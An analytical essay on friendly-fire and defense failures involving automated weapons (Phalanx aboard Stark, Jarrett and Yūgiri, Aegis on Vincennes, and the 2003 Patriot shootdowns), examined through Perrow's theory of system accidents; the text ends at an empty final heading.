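The gun also had a wrongly connected wire, which had occasionally caused it to fail one of its routine tests. The captain, Glenn Brindel, did not report this because an officer had told him that the gun still worked and a replacement part was on order. The crew had not test-fired the gun since March 22, and some wrongly believed they could do so only in an approved gunnery area.

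The crew had much more time than the roughly 18 seconds an operator has to prevent an automatic burst. At 21:03, when the jet was 80 kilometers away, a sailor asked to warn it by radio, and the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's defense on that watch, said "No, wait". The jet turned toward the ship at 21:05, about 60 kilometers away, and nobody in the combat information center noticed. The jet fired its first missile at 21:07, which hit at 21:09. Even counting only from the turn, the crew had about four minutes to ready the gun.

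Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The worry was sensible, since the gun had no IFF and Iraqi aircraft flew over US ships every day. But the crew had left the gun in stand-by with nobody at the console, which is different from keeping it in manual.

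According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report*, an Iraqi Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz three days earlier but never turned toward it. With the same few minutes to act, the Coontz's crew asked the jet to identify itself, turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys.

It is uncertain whether Stark's gun would have stopped the missiles. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the gun might have countered both if it had been in automatic and the ship had turned. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and Stark's only Phalanx stood near the stern. NavWeaps gives the mount's swing as about 150 degrees to either side. Measured from dead astern, that swing leaves a blind wedge of about 60 degrees centered on the bow, and the missiles flew in along its edge. Stark had held the same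 course since 20:24, when the crew began a full-power engine run, and stayed on it after the run ended.

In Perrow's terms, the Stark incident was a component failure accident, not a system accident like Three Mile Island. The radar's automatic tracker was out of order, and an operator had silenced the missile alarm because it went off too easily. The captain thought the ship was at a higher state of readiness than his watch officers did. These failures hardly interacted. Each removed one defense against the missiles, with predictable results. Even if the failures had interacted, the crew's avoidable mistakes would disqualify the incident as a system accident.

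The Navy reprimanded the captain and the tactical action officer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Perrow distrusts findings that blame operators, but the conduct of Coontz's crew is some evidence that the people on watch made a difference. A year later, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes were still thinking about the attack.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

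On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi positions. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that decoys radar-guided missiles. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff and hit Missouri. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four shells struck. One went through thin metal and across a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

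This account comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of an investigation into who had been exposed to depleted uranium. The investigators had little reason to find out why the gun fired and wrote only that it "malfunctioned" "for some reason", which is weak evidence of a mechanical fault.

They also placed the burst during a real attack, when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile flying toward Missouri. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts it later the same day, after Gloucester had left. In this version, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well blown up by Iraqi troops and warned that a missile was probably coming. Missouri launched chaff, but there was no missile. The chaff fell between the two American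 ships, and Jarrett's gun was already in automatic mode.

The later time seems more likely, because The War Zone reports that the Silkworm had been out of range of Jarrett's gun that morning. Missouri's crew also had good reason to use chaff again. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, chaff and flares had confused the missile's guidance in the morning attack, and the missile crossed close behind the ship.

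Phalanx selects targets by speed and course, so it should ignore a drifting chaff cloud. In tests aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, an early model picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands under heavy jamming. Aboard Jarrett, the filter may have failed, or the chaff may still have been moving fast from its launcher when the radar found it, in which case the gun followed its criteria correctly. The public evidence is not enough to tell which happened. Chaff and automatic mode are evidently not enough by themselves to make a Phalanx fire, because Missouri's own four Phalanxes were in automatic during the morning attack and did not fire.

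Jarrett's shells hit a ship well beyond Phalanx's effective range, the distance at which it can reliably hit a target. Stray shells can fly almost four times that far, so they could land anywhere in an area up to 14 times the area the gun can defend. A crew that checks for friendly ships only within effective range will overlook most of the ships its shells could hit.

### Yūgiri

On June 4, 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US Navy A-6E Intruder that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face.

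Suspicion first fell on the gun. Japanese defense officials said it was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996). Japan's naval chief then blamed human error, according to Aviation Week's *FRIENDLY-FIRE PROBE CONTINUES*.

In October the official inquiry reached the same conclusion. It found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996). The newspaper did not report which mode the gun was in. An order to fire is consistent with manual mode, but the officer could also have been ordering a switch to automatic.

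The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes the drill, in which the crew had to identify the jet first, then find the target it was towing and open fire. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or 175 meters per second. US officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind, which would put it 23 seconds after the jet. A Japanese official said the cable was only 100 meters long, which would put the target less than 0.6 seconds after the jet.

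The longer cable is more plausible, because firing thousands of rounds a minute at something 100 meters behind a crewed aircraft would be reckless. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) also noted that aircraft typically tow such targets as much as three miles behind them. The drill therefore had built-in slack, which the gunnery officer eliminated by giving one order too early.

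If the gun was in manual, the Yūgiri incident is evidence against relying on human approval to prevent fratricide. Approval helps only when the operator knows what the gun is pointing at, and without a camera, Yūgiri's operator could not see whether it was aimed at a jet or a six-foot target on a cable.

### USS Gravely

On January 30, 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to destroy a cruise missile that the Houthis had fired into the Red Sea from Yemen. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes officials who told CNN that the missile came within a mile of the ship. US destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more. US Central Command reported no injuries or damage.

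The gun's maximum effective range is roughly a mile, so the short distance does not mean Phalanx reacted late. The larger failure was that the ship's other defenses did not stop the missile, and officials have not explained why. At 300 meters per second, the missile would have taken about 38 seconds to fly from eight miles away to one mile, and would have been 5 seconds from the ship when the gun destroyed it. With so little time, it seems likely that Phalanx fired in automatic mode, but an alert operator could have fired it manually, and a defense official declined to give details.

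This was the first time a US ship had used Phalanx in that campaign. By then, US destroyers and aircraft had shot down at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles, so the gun was very rarely needed.

### Where the system ends

Phalanx is arguably linear because one mount does everything with its own radars, and because its short range leaves most other objects, such as airliners at cruising height, far out of reach. No fault in the four incidents demonstrably spread through the gun in a way that confused its operators. The bad wire aboard Stark was a known problem in one part, and the sequence of events aboard Yūgiri was simple enough to describe in one sentence.

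The opposing view is that the gun's surroundings are part of the system. Phalanx's behavior depends on the ship's heading, what aircraft are nearby and what other ships are launching. If The War Zone's account is right, a false warning from Exeter led Missouri to launch chaff, the chaff drew fire from Jarrett, and the shells hit Missouri. Everyone involved had acted reasonably. The ships were connected by physical closeness, which Perrow counts as a mark of complexity, and not by a shared faulty component.

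If everything near a system counts as part of it, this argument makes every system complex, and the chart no longer separates them. Even a dam has surroundings, including the weather and the towns downstream. A more useful test is whether the people in charge of the gun could see and control the other part at the time. Stark's crew chose their own heading, and Yūgiri's crew knew that a plane would arrive ahead of the target, but Jarrett's crew could not control when or where Missouri launched its chaff.

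The surroundings made the gun complex in only one of the four incidents, and the cause of that one is the least well documented. Even there, the navy could have foreseen the danger, because chaff is designed to look like a target on radar. Phalanx is close to linear on a ship sailing alone. Among ships that use decoys and automatic guns close together, it moves somewhat toward the complex side of the chart, though probably not as far as Aegis. Only a few outside things matter: friendly aircraft, decoys, towed targets and ships in the line of fire.

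### A mistaken shot and a silent gun

The burst that Jarrett's gun fired automatically left some dents and a hole. The attack on Stark, whose gun was in stand-by, killed 37 people and caused damage that the Navy estimated at $142 million, plus or minus 40 percent. On these two cases alone, leaving the gun in stand-by looks far worse than letting it fire automatically.

Luck accounts for part of the difference, since the shell that crossed the berth could have killed someone, and a burst at a two-seat jet could kill both aviators. But if readying Stark's gun and turning the ship had given only a one-in-four chance of stopping both missiles, those steps would still have saved nine lives on average, as many as the crews of four or five such jets. A mistaken shot at a full transport helicopter could kill more people than that.

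How often each danger arises also matters. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 missions against shipping in the nine months before the attack on USS Stark, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and had not attacked a US warship. A gun left in automatic mode at all times would have encountered harmless aircraft much more often than missiles.

Crews can change the setting during a voyage. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that Stark's tactical action officer should have switched Phalanx to automatic when the jet turned toward the ship. The jet was still about 18 kilometers away when its first missile hit, well out of the gun's range, so Phalanx could have fired at the missiles without endangering the pilot. But the switch depended on someone noticing the turn, and the officer saw it only at about the time the jet fired its first missile.

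## The investigation of the USS Vincennes shootdown, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's crew mistook the climbing Airbus for an F-14 fighter diving at them. Captain Will Rogers decided to shoot and turned the firing key, and a crew member pressed the button that authorized the launch, so no automatic mode fired the missiles. The ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode but had hold-fire on. The case is therefore evidence about how people use automated information rather than how well an automatic mode chooses targets.

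Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, with many deletions, and comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Both defended Rogers but disagreed about which of the crew's errors mattered.

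### Seven minutes

After the attack on USS Stark, the Navy had told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft, and US intelligence had warned of an attack around the July 4 weekend. On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats fired at Vincennes's helicopter. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed in on the boats and opened fire at 10:13 local time.

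Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes late. It flew inside an airway 20 nautical miles (37 km) wide, about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) west of the center line. Vincennes was also just west of that line, so the airliner flew almost straight toward the ship.

| Local time | Recorded distance and altitude | Air picture | Gun battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, just after takeoff | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" | Both ships have been firing for four minutes |
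| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew sends its first radio warning | Vincennes fires on another group of boats |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 | One of the two main guns jams, and the ship turns hard to aim the other |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The crew tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away | Books and loose equipment fall in the combat information center |
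| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire, and some operators report a descent | Rogers keeps his own display on the boats |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The reports of descent continue | The battle continues |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Two missiles launch and hit the airliner at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | The battle continues until 10:33 |

Some of these times are estimates, because Fogarty had to fit witnesses' memories around the recorded events. He calculated that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

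The task force commander in Bahrain had agreed that Rogers could engage the aircraft at 20 miles if the crew warned it first, but the commander had no live data link to check the ship's reports. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held off because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he waited until it was 11 miles away.

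The evidence is against Iran's accusation, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, that the United States shot the airliner down deliberately. The crew called the aircraft an F-14 when they asked for permission to fire, and 25 minutes after the launch they reported that they had destroyed one.

### What the recordings can settle

Aegis recorded its radar tracks, the IFF replies, the data-link messages and many of the operators' button presses, and Navy engineers recovered almost all of these data. The airliner climbed continuously from takeoff until the missiles hit, and throughout that time it answered IFF queries with its correct civilian code, 6760. The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from Vincennes, also saw it climb. A British warship, HMS Beaver, recorded the warnings on the civilian distress frequency.

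Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that the ship did not record its internal voice circuits. The engineers also could not recover what Rogers, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer did at their consoles. Accounts of what people said in the room and what the captain looked at therefore rely on memory.

Those memories may not be independent of one another. About nine and a half hours after the shootdown, Vincennes sent a report that had the aircraft descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, with military code 1100 and civilian code 6675. None of this fits the recordings. Fogarty's team began its interviews three days later, and several witnesses gave the same numbers or very similar ones. They may have seen those numbers on their screens, or picked them up from one another or from the report.

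### A fighter's IFF code

The identification supervisor had two ways of reading IFF. The main Aegis system matched each reply to a track, and it recorded only the airliner's civilian code. He also had a separate control unit, which showed replies from whatever distance he had set. According to Fogarty, the false F-14 came from this unit:

1. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds.
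2. The airliner moved toward the ship, but the unit did not follow the selected aircraft. It went on showing replies from near the airport.
3. The weather that day created ducts, layers of air near the sea surface that carry radio waves beyond the horizon. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have answered a query from the ship.
4. The unit displayed a Mode 2 reply, which is military, with the code 1100. US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

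The supervisor checked the airline schedule and ruled out the flight, probably because it was late. He then announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

Nothing in this sequence was broken, and each step was harmless alone, which is close to what Perrow means by an unplanned interaction. This account is partly guesswork, because no recording shows where the Mode 2 reply came from. Crist accepted that the unit had received the reply and said it appeared only once.

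Once the crew had labeled the aircraft an F-14, their tests could hardly correct the error. They sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. Some of the military warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot had no reason to answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian frequency either, because he was busy climbing and talking to two control centers. The crew also pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, but airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect this. An F-14 with its radar off would have been just as quiet, so the aircraft's silence was weak evidence for the same reasons that a missing IFF reply is.

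Experience also suggested, wrongly in this case, that an aircraft that needed challenging would be military. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. Crews therefore had little practice with airliners that looked suspicious.

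At 10:21 one officer saw the aircraft climbing slowly, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

### One number, two aircraft

Ships on a tactical data link give each track a number so that everyone can refer to an aircraft by the same number. In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) used Fogarty's data and interviews with Rogers to reconstruct how one of those numbers came to refer to a different aircraft.

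1. Vincennes and Sides detected the airliner at almost the same moment. Vincennes numbered it 4474. Sides used a number from outside its assigned block, dropped off the link, and on its return reported the aircraft again as 4131.
2. Aegis matched the two tracks automatically, adopted 4131 and returned 4474 to the pool of unused numbers. It did not alert the operators.
3. The destroyer USS Spruance had given the number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack jet over the Gulf of Oman. At about 10:22 the British ship HMS Manchester joined Vincennes's link and passed that track on.
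4. Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed the number into a console instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The recordings confirm part of this. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. It was 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so it was plainly not the airliner. The track number had been reassigned from the airliner to another aircraft, and at least one person aboard Vincennes looked at the wrong aircraft.

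The account of Rogers's question and the answer he received comes from his own recollection, and nobody has identified who replied. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* nevertheless presents the exchange as fact. Fogarty wrote that no track crossover had occurred, but he meant that no two aircraft had carried track number 4131 at the same time. That is true, but it does not address the reuse of track number 4474.

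Dotterway took the idea further and argued that eight crew members who remembered a descent had been looking at the A-6. Her best evidence is that two operators recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's 448, while the airliner never exceeded 385. But a console shows a selected track's distance next to its altitude, and the A-6 was 110 miles away. The people who remembered a descent placed the aircraft within about 30 miles, and most of them within 20. The A-6's track also disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it.

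Her statistics add little evidence of a second aircraft. She removed the recollections that agreed with the airliner's climb, along with a few that fitted neither aircraft. The rest lay closer to a descending line, and the correlation between time and altitude strengthened from -0.49 to -0.84. But removing points that show a climb tends to leave a descent, whether the witnesses had seen a second aircraft or had all heard the same mistaken report.

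If the captain's memory is right, the reuse of the track number probably explains one wrong answer he received. Even one wrong answer at 20 miles could have mattered a lot, because it would have seemed to confirm what some of the crew already believed.

### Altitude without a trend

The large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console. The readout had no arrow to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next.

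In its radio warnings, the crew correctly gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Anyone in the room who had followed those warnings would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. He worried that the gun battle was distracting the officers, so he used every pause on the voice circuit to update them, and witnesses said he ended up yelling. He remembered reporting range and altitude at every mile from 11 miles in. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only the range, which really was falling, and that listeners mistook it for the altitude. The coordinator might also have confused the two on his own readout.

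Rogers's air-warfare adviser, who was also handling the radio link to headquarters, passed on the report of a descent as fact without checking the readout in front of him. Normally the anti-air warfare coordinator would have been a second check, but for Gulf operations Rogers had moved most of that job to the adviser. The officer left in the coordinator's seat had not finished qualifying for it. Many people who did not belong on the voice circuit had joined it, and it became so overloaded that the crew had to switch to another.

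In Perrow's terms, the circuit and the adviser were common-mode connections. The gun battle and the air picture both depended on them, so problems with one affected the other.

### Whether the errors mattered

Crowe thought that the errors did not change the outcome. He argued that even if no one had reported the aircraft as an F-14, it would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe also doubted that the reports of descent had determined Rogers's decision to fire, but Crist thought the last of them "may have been pivotal".

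If Crowe is right, the strange interactions among IFF units, track numbers and readouts mattered little. The ship would still have shot down an unidentified aircraft that flew toward it from Bandar Abbas during a gun battle and did not answer. The cause would then be the rules and the situation, and we could learn little about interactive complexity from the case.

Crist's view seems more likely to be right. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile line because one piece of evidence was missing, so he was evidently weighing what he heard. Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer system.

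### Stress and its critics

Fogarty could not reconcile the recordings with the testimony, so he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The petty officer expected an attacking F-14 and may have altered or ignored, without realizing it, data that did not fit. Fogarty's report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

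Rogers disputed this explanation. Roberts quotes a passage from Rogers's memoir in which a Navy medical team called it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced, would misread their displays in the same way. This objection assumes that the five reached their views separately, and Crowe noted that it was not clear they had. One person may have misread a number and the others heard him say it.

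Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, makes a stronger complaint, that stress came to be treated as an established cause without any new evidence about the ship. Fogarty had offered it as a possibility. In October 1988 five psychologists, relying on his report and his superiors' comments, told Congress that human failings under stress had clearly contributed, and Congress funded research into decisions under stress.

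In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Gene Rochlin (1990) accepted that the crew were under stress but denied that this explained anything. Rochlin, who studied large technical organizations at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that battle is always stressful and that a warship that cannot work under stress has failed as a weapon, however well its electronics perform. He objected to the Navy's conclusion that Aegis had worked perfectly, comparing it to calling an operation a success when the patient has died. In his view, the investigators concentrated on whether Rogers was justified given what he had been told, when they should have asked why he had been told it.

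Rochlin distinguished "control", in which people have a complete model of a situation and steer events to match it, from "management", in which they accept that their picture is uncertain and keep correcting it. He thought that Aegis had pushed the Vincennes crew toward control, so that they reacted within the script they already had. His main evidence was that the crew of the Sides, who had simpler equipment, correctly judged the aircraft to be no threat.

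Rochlin wrote that Vincennes and Sides were in "precisely the same circumstances", which is wrong. Sides was not in a gun battle, and the airliner was not flying toward it. The captain of Sides, David Carlson, gave the aircraft's expected distance from his ship as one of his reasons for dismissing it as a threat. Rochlin did concede that Sides was under less pressure.

Carlson's next decision supports Rochlin's argument better than the comparison does. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information. Two of his sailors remembered recognizing the aircraft as a regular Iranian passenger flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson's ship could have served as a check on Vincennes, but the reputation of Aegis helped prevent that.

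### What made the coupling tight

Aegis tracked the airliner from 47 miles, but the decision to fire was Rogers's, so the speed of the system did not set the pace. He had 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide, and a slower radar would have left him less. That is almost four times the 56 seconds that a crew might have against a low-flying missile detected at 25 kilometers.

The rules mattered more than the need for Rogers's approval, which added little slack because his crew believed that an attacker would get through if they did nothing. Any unresolved doubt therefore became a reason to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. In effect, the crew needed evidence that the aircraft was harmless, and their tests gave an airliner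 almost no way to provide it.

The deadline also depended partly on judgment. Iran had missiles that an aircraft could fire at a ship from up to 13 miles away, but an F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within 2 miles. The airliner would have taken about 76 seconds to fly from 10 miles away to 2. Carlson doubted that F-14s were much of a threat to ships. Rogers thought F-14s could carry the missiles. Waiting would also have brought the target closer to the minimum range of his own weapons.

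The decision to fight there was also disputed. In 1992 John Barry and Roger Charles, writing in Newsweek, accused the Navy of covering up a fiasco caused by an overeager captain and a panicked crew. Roberts treats two of the factual points as settled: the ship was in Iranian waters, although its crew claimed otherwise in radio warnings, and no merchant ship was under attack. President Reagan had called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" in his statement of July 3 (Reagan Library, 1988). Fogarty likewise accepted that the boats had fired first and then turned toward the US ships, and he found no negligence.

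The battle tightened the coupling by taking up the captain's attention and keeping the ship under an airport's departure route. At 380 knots, every extra 10 miles would have given the crew about another minute and a half. Fogarty found that air routes cover at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, so a warship there could hardly avoid them all. But an airliner crossing at cruising height looks much less like an attacker than one that has just taken off from a base with F-14s. Of the three factors, the choice to fight under that route seems to have shortened the time most, though the rules made the lack of time deadly.

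Whether the shootdown was a system accident in Perrow's sense also depends on how one judges that choice. If Rogers sought a fight, he made an avoidable mistake and the shootdown would not qualify, even though its details resemble a system accident far more than those of any of the four Phalanx incidents do.

Fogarty recommended no discipline and no change to the rules of engagement. Crist gave the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for not checking his information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to look for a way to make the IFF control unit follow the selected aircraft. Neither he nor Crowe proposed anything about reused track numbers. Roberts cites Perrow's warning that such corrections can make a system more interdependent, and the IFF proposal is a small example. It would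 prevent the identification supervisor's mistake, but selecting a track would then also change what a second instrument displayed.

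## Investigations of the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing all three people aboard the two jets. In the F/A-18 case, an officer apparently set off an automatic launch by accident, whereas the captain of USS Vincennes had meant to fire.

Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, explained that the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's emissions. In both shootdowns, the crews believed they were firing at a missile.

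Because of this belief, the jets lost most of the protection that friendly aircraft normally had. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* quotes a Patriot battery commander as saying that a crew could not engage an unknown aircraft in a safe corridor, even if its IFF had failed. Radar planes or the air operations center were supposed to identify it. But those rules covered objects the computer had labeled as aircraft, and a jet with a missile's symbol fell under the rules for missiles.

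The public evidence is incomplete. The British published a six-page summary of their inquiry, and Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, published short statements of its findings. The US Army's reports are classified, but Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the Army, quoted a few phrases from them in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) When MIT Technology Review investigated the causes in 2005, the Army and Central Command would not comment beyond their official reports.

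### Tornado ZG710

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, just after it had begun to descend, at 2:48 a.m. local time (still March 22 in GMT). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a British board of inquiry, which had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from both countries.

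The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The system's IFF query got no reply. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board counted those rules among eight contributory factors because they were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a mislabeled friendly aircraft.

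Patriot recognizes hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. A jet descending toward Ali Al Salem met these criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A missing IFF reply was itself one of the classification criteria. The board concluded that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. The silent transponder therefore contributed to the misclassification and removed the evidence that could have corrected it. The computer's identification relied on the IFF and the operator relied on the computer, so the three were less independent than Scharre suggests when he describes them as independent systems that all failed.

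Nobody knew that the transponder had failed. Mode 4 had worked when the ground crew tested it before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft reported nothing wrong, yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any query during the mission. The board thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, and learned that some such failures triggered no warning in the cockpit.

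The navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times, but the switches showed only what the crew had selected, not whether the IFF was working. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island similarly showed only the signal sent to the valve. Procedures existed for flying with a failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew had no reason to use them. The board also found that the instructions for such flights were misleading.

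The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation. The board thought a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognize the jet as friendly. Knowing whether any Iraqi aircraft were flying nearby would also have helped, because an anti-radiation missile normally comes from an aircraft.

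The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board suspected that the poor communications had made the codes hard to get. The missing equipment was what Perrow calls a common-mode connection, because its absence weakened both the air picture and the IFF.

In a master's thesis at MIT, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) argues that the Mode 1 codes would have served as a second check. This depends on which part of the transponder had failed. If it had lost all power, the jet could not have replied in Mode 1 either. McCarthy also notes that the radio relay was too slow for the crew to ask headquarters about an approaching missile. But the crew could have used the relay beforehand to get the codes, which an operator can enter by hand.

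Finally, the jet was where it was supposed to be, following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but the planners who wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles might fly.

### One minute

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The system had classified the jet from only the first part of its descent, and the board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. A missile that homes on a radar keeps flying toward it, whereas a jet approaching a runway has to turn or level off.

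The engagement therefore had some slack, but the Army had trained its crews not to use it. The crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the board's words. They had practiced recognizing generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. According to Hawley, the Army's own investigators criticized the same habits and judged Patriot too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

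The summary does not give how long a delay was needed or how much of the minute the crew used. If the jet had kept its missile symbol for the full minute, waiting would have risked a hit on the radar. But the crew could have waited for part of the minute at little risk, because they could still have fired in time.

Hawley gives a much shorter decision time for the Tornado than the board does, less than 10 seconds, in a passage on how little time crews have against ballistic missiles. He does not explain the figure and may have been measuring something else, such as the time left after the IFF query. The board's estimate seems more reliable because of the evidence the board had. The difference matters because the crew could have done little in 10 seconds.

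Central Command put more weight on the jet's equipment. It concluded that the failed IFF had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado and that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This conclusion is accurate but incomplete, because the procedures themselves contributed to the shootdown.

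### Which mode the Tornado's attackers used

Sources disagree about whether the battery was in automatic mode. Scharre says it was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the shot. The British summary does not name the mode, but it says the crew launched the missile and discusses what would have happened if they had delayed firing. Both details in the summary are consistent with a shot that needed approval.

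The evidence for automatic mode is more general. In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the Pentagon would examine Patriot's automated engagement mode as a possible cause, but this was not a finding. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol across the whole war as "largely automatic". Hawley writes that a change made after the Tornado's loss let Patriot "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that batteries were already using it.

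At least one battery seems to have been in automatic mode that day. Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a battle log recording that, about 12 hours before the Tornado's loss, a battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and fired before the crew could override it. The excerpt does not identify the battery. The Army's usual count of 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against aircraft, does not include this one.

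These accounts could all be correct, because a battery's automatic mode can be limited to ballistic missiles. The computer had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile rather than a ballistic missile, so an operator probably approved the shot. If so, the approval step gave the crew time to question the label, but they had been taught not to doubt the computer.

### Launchers in standby

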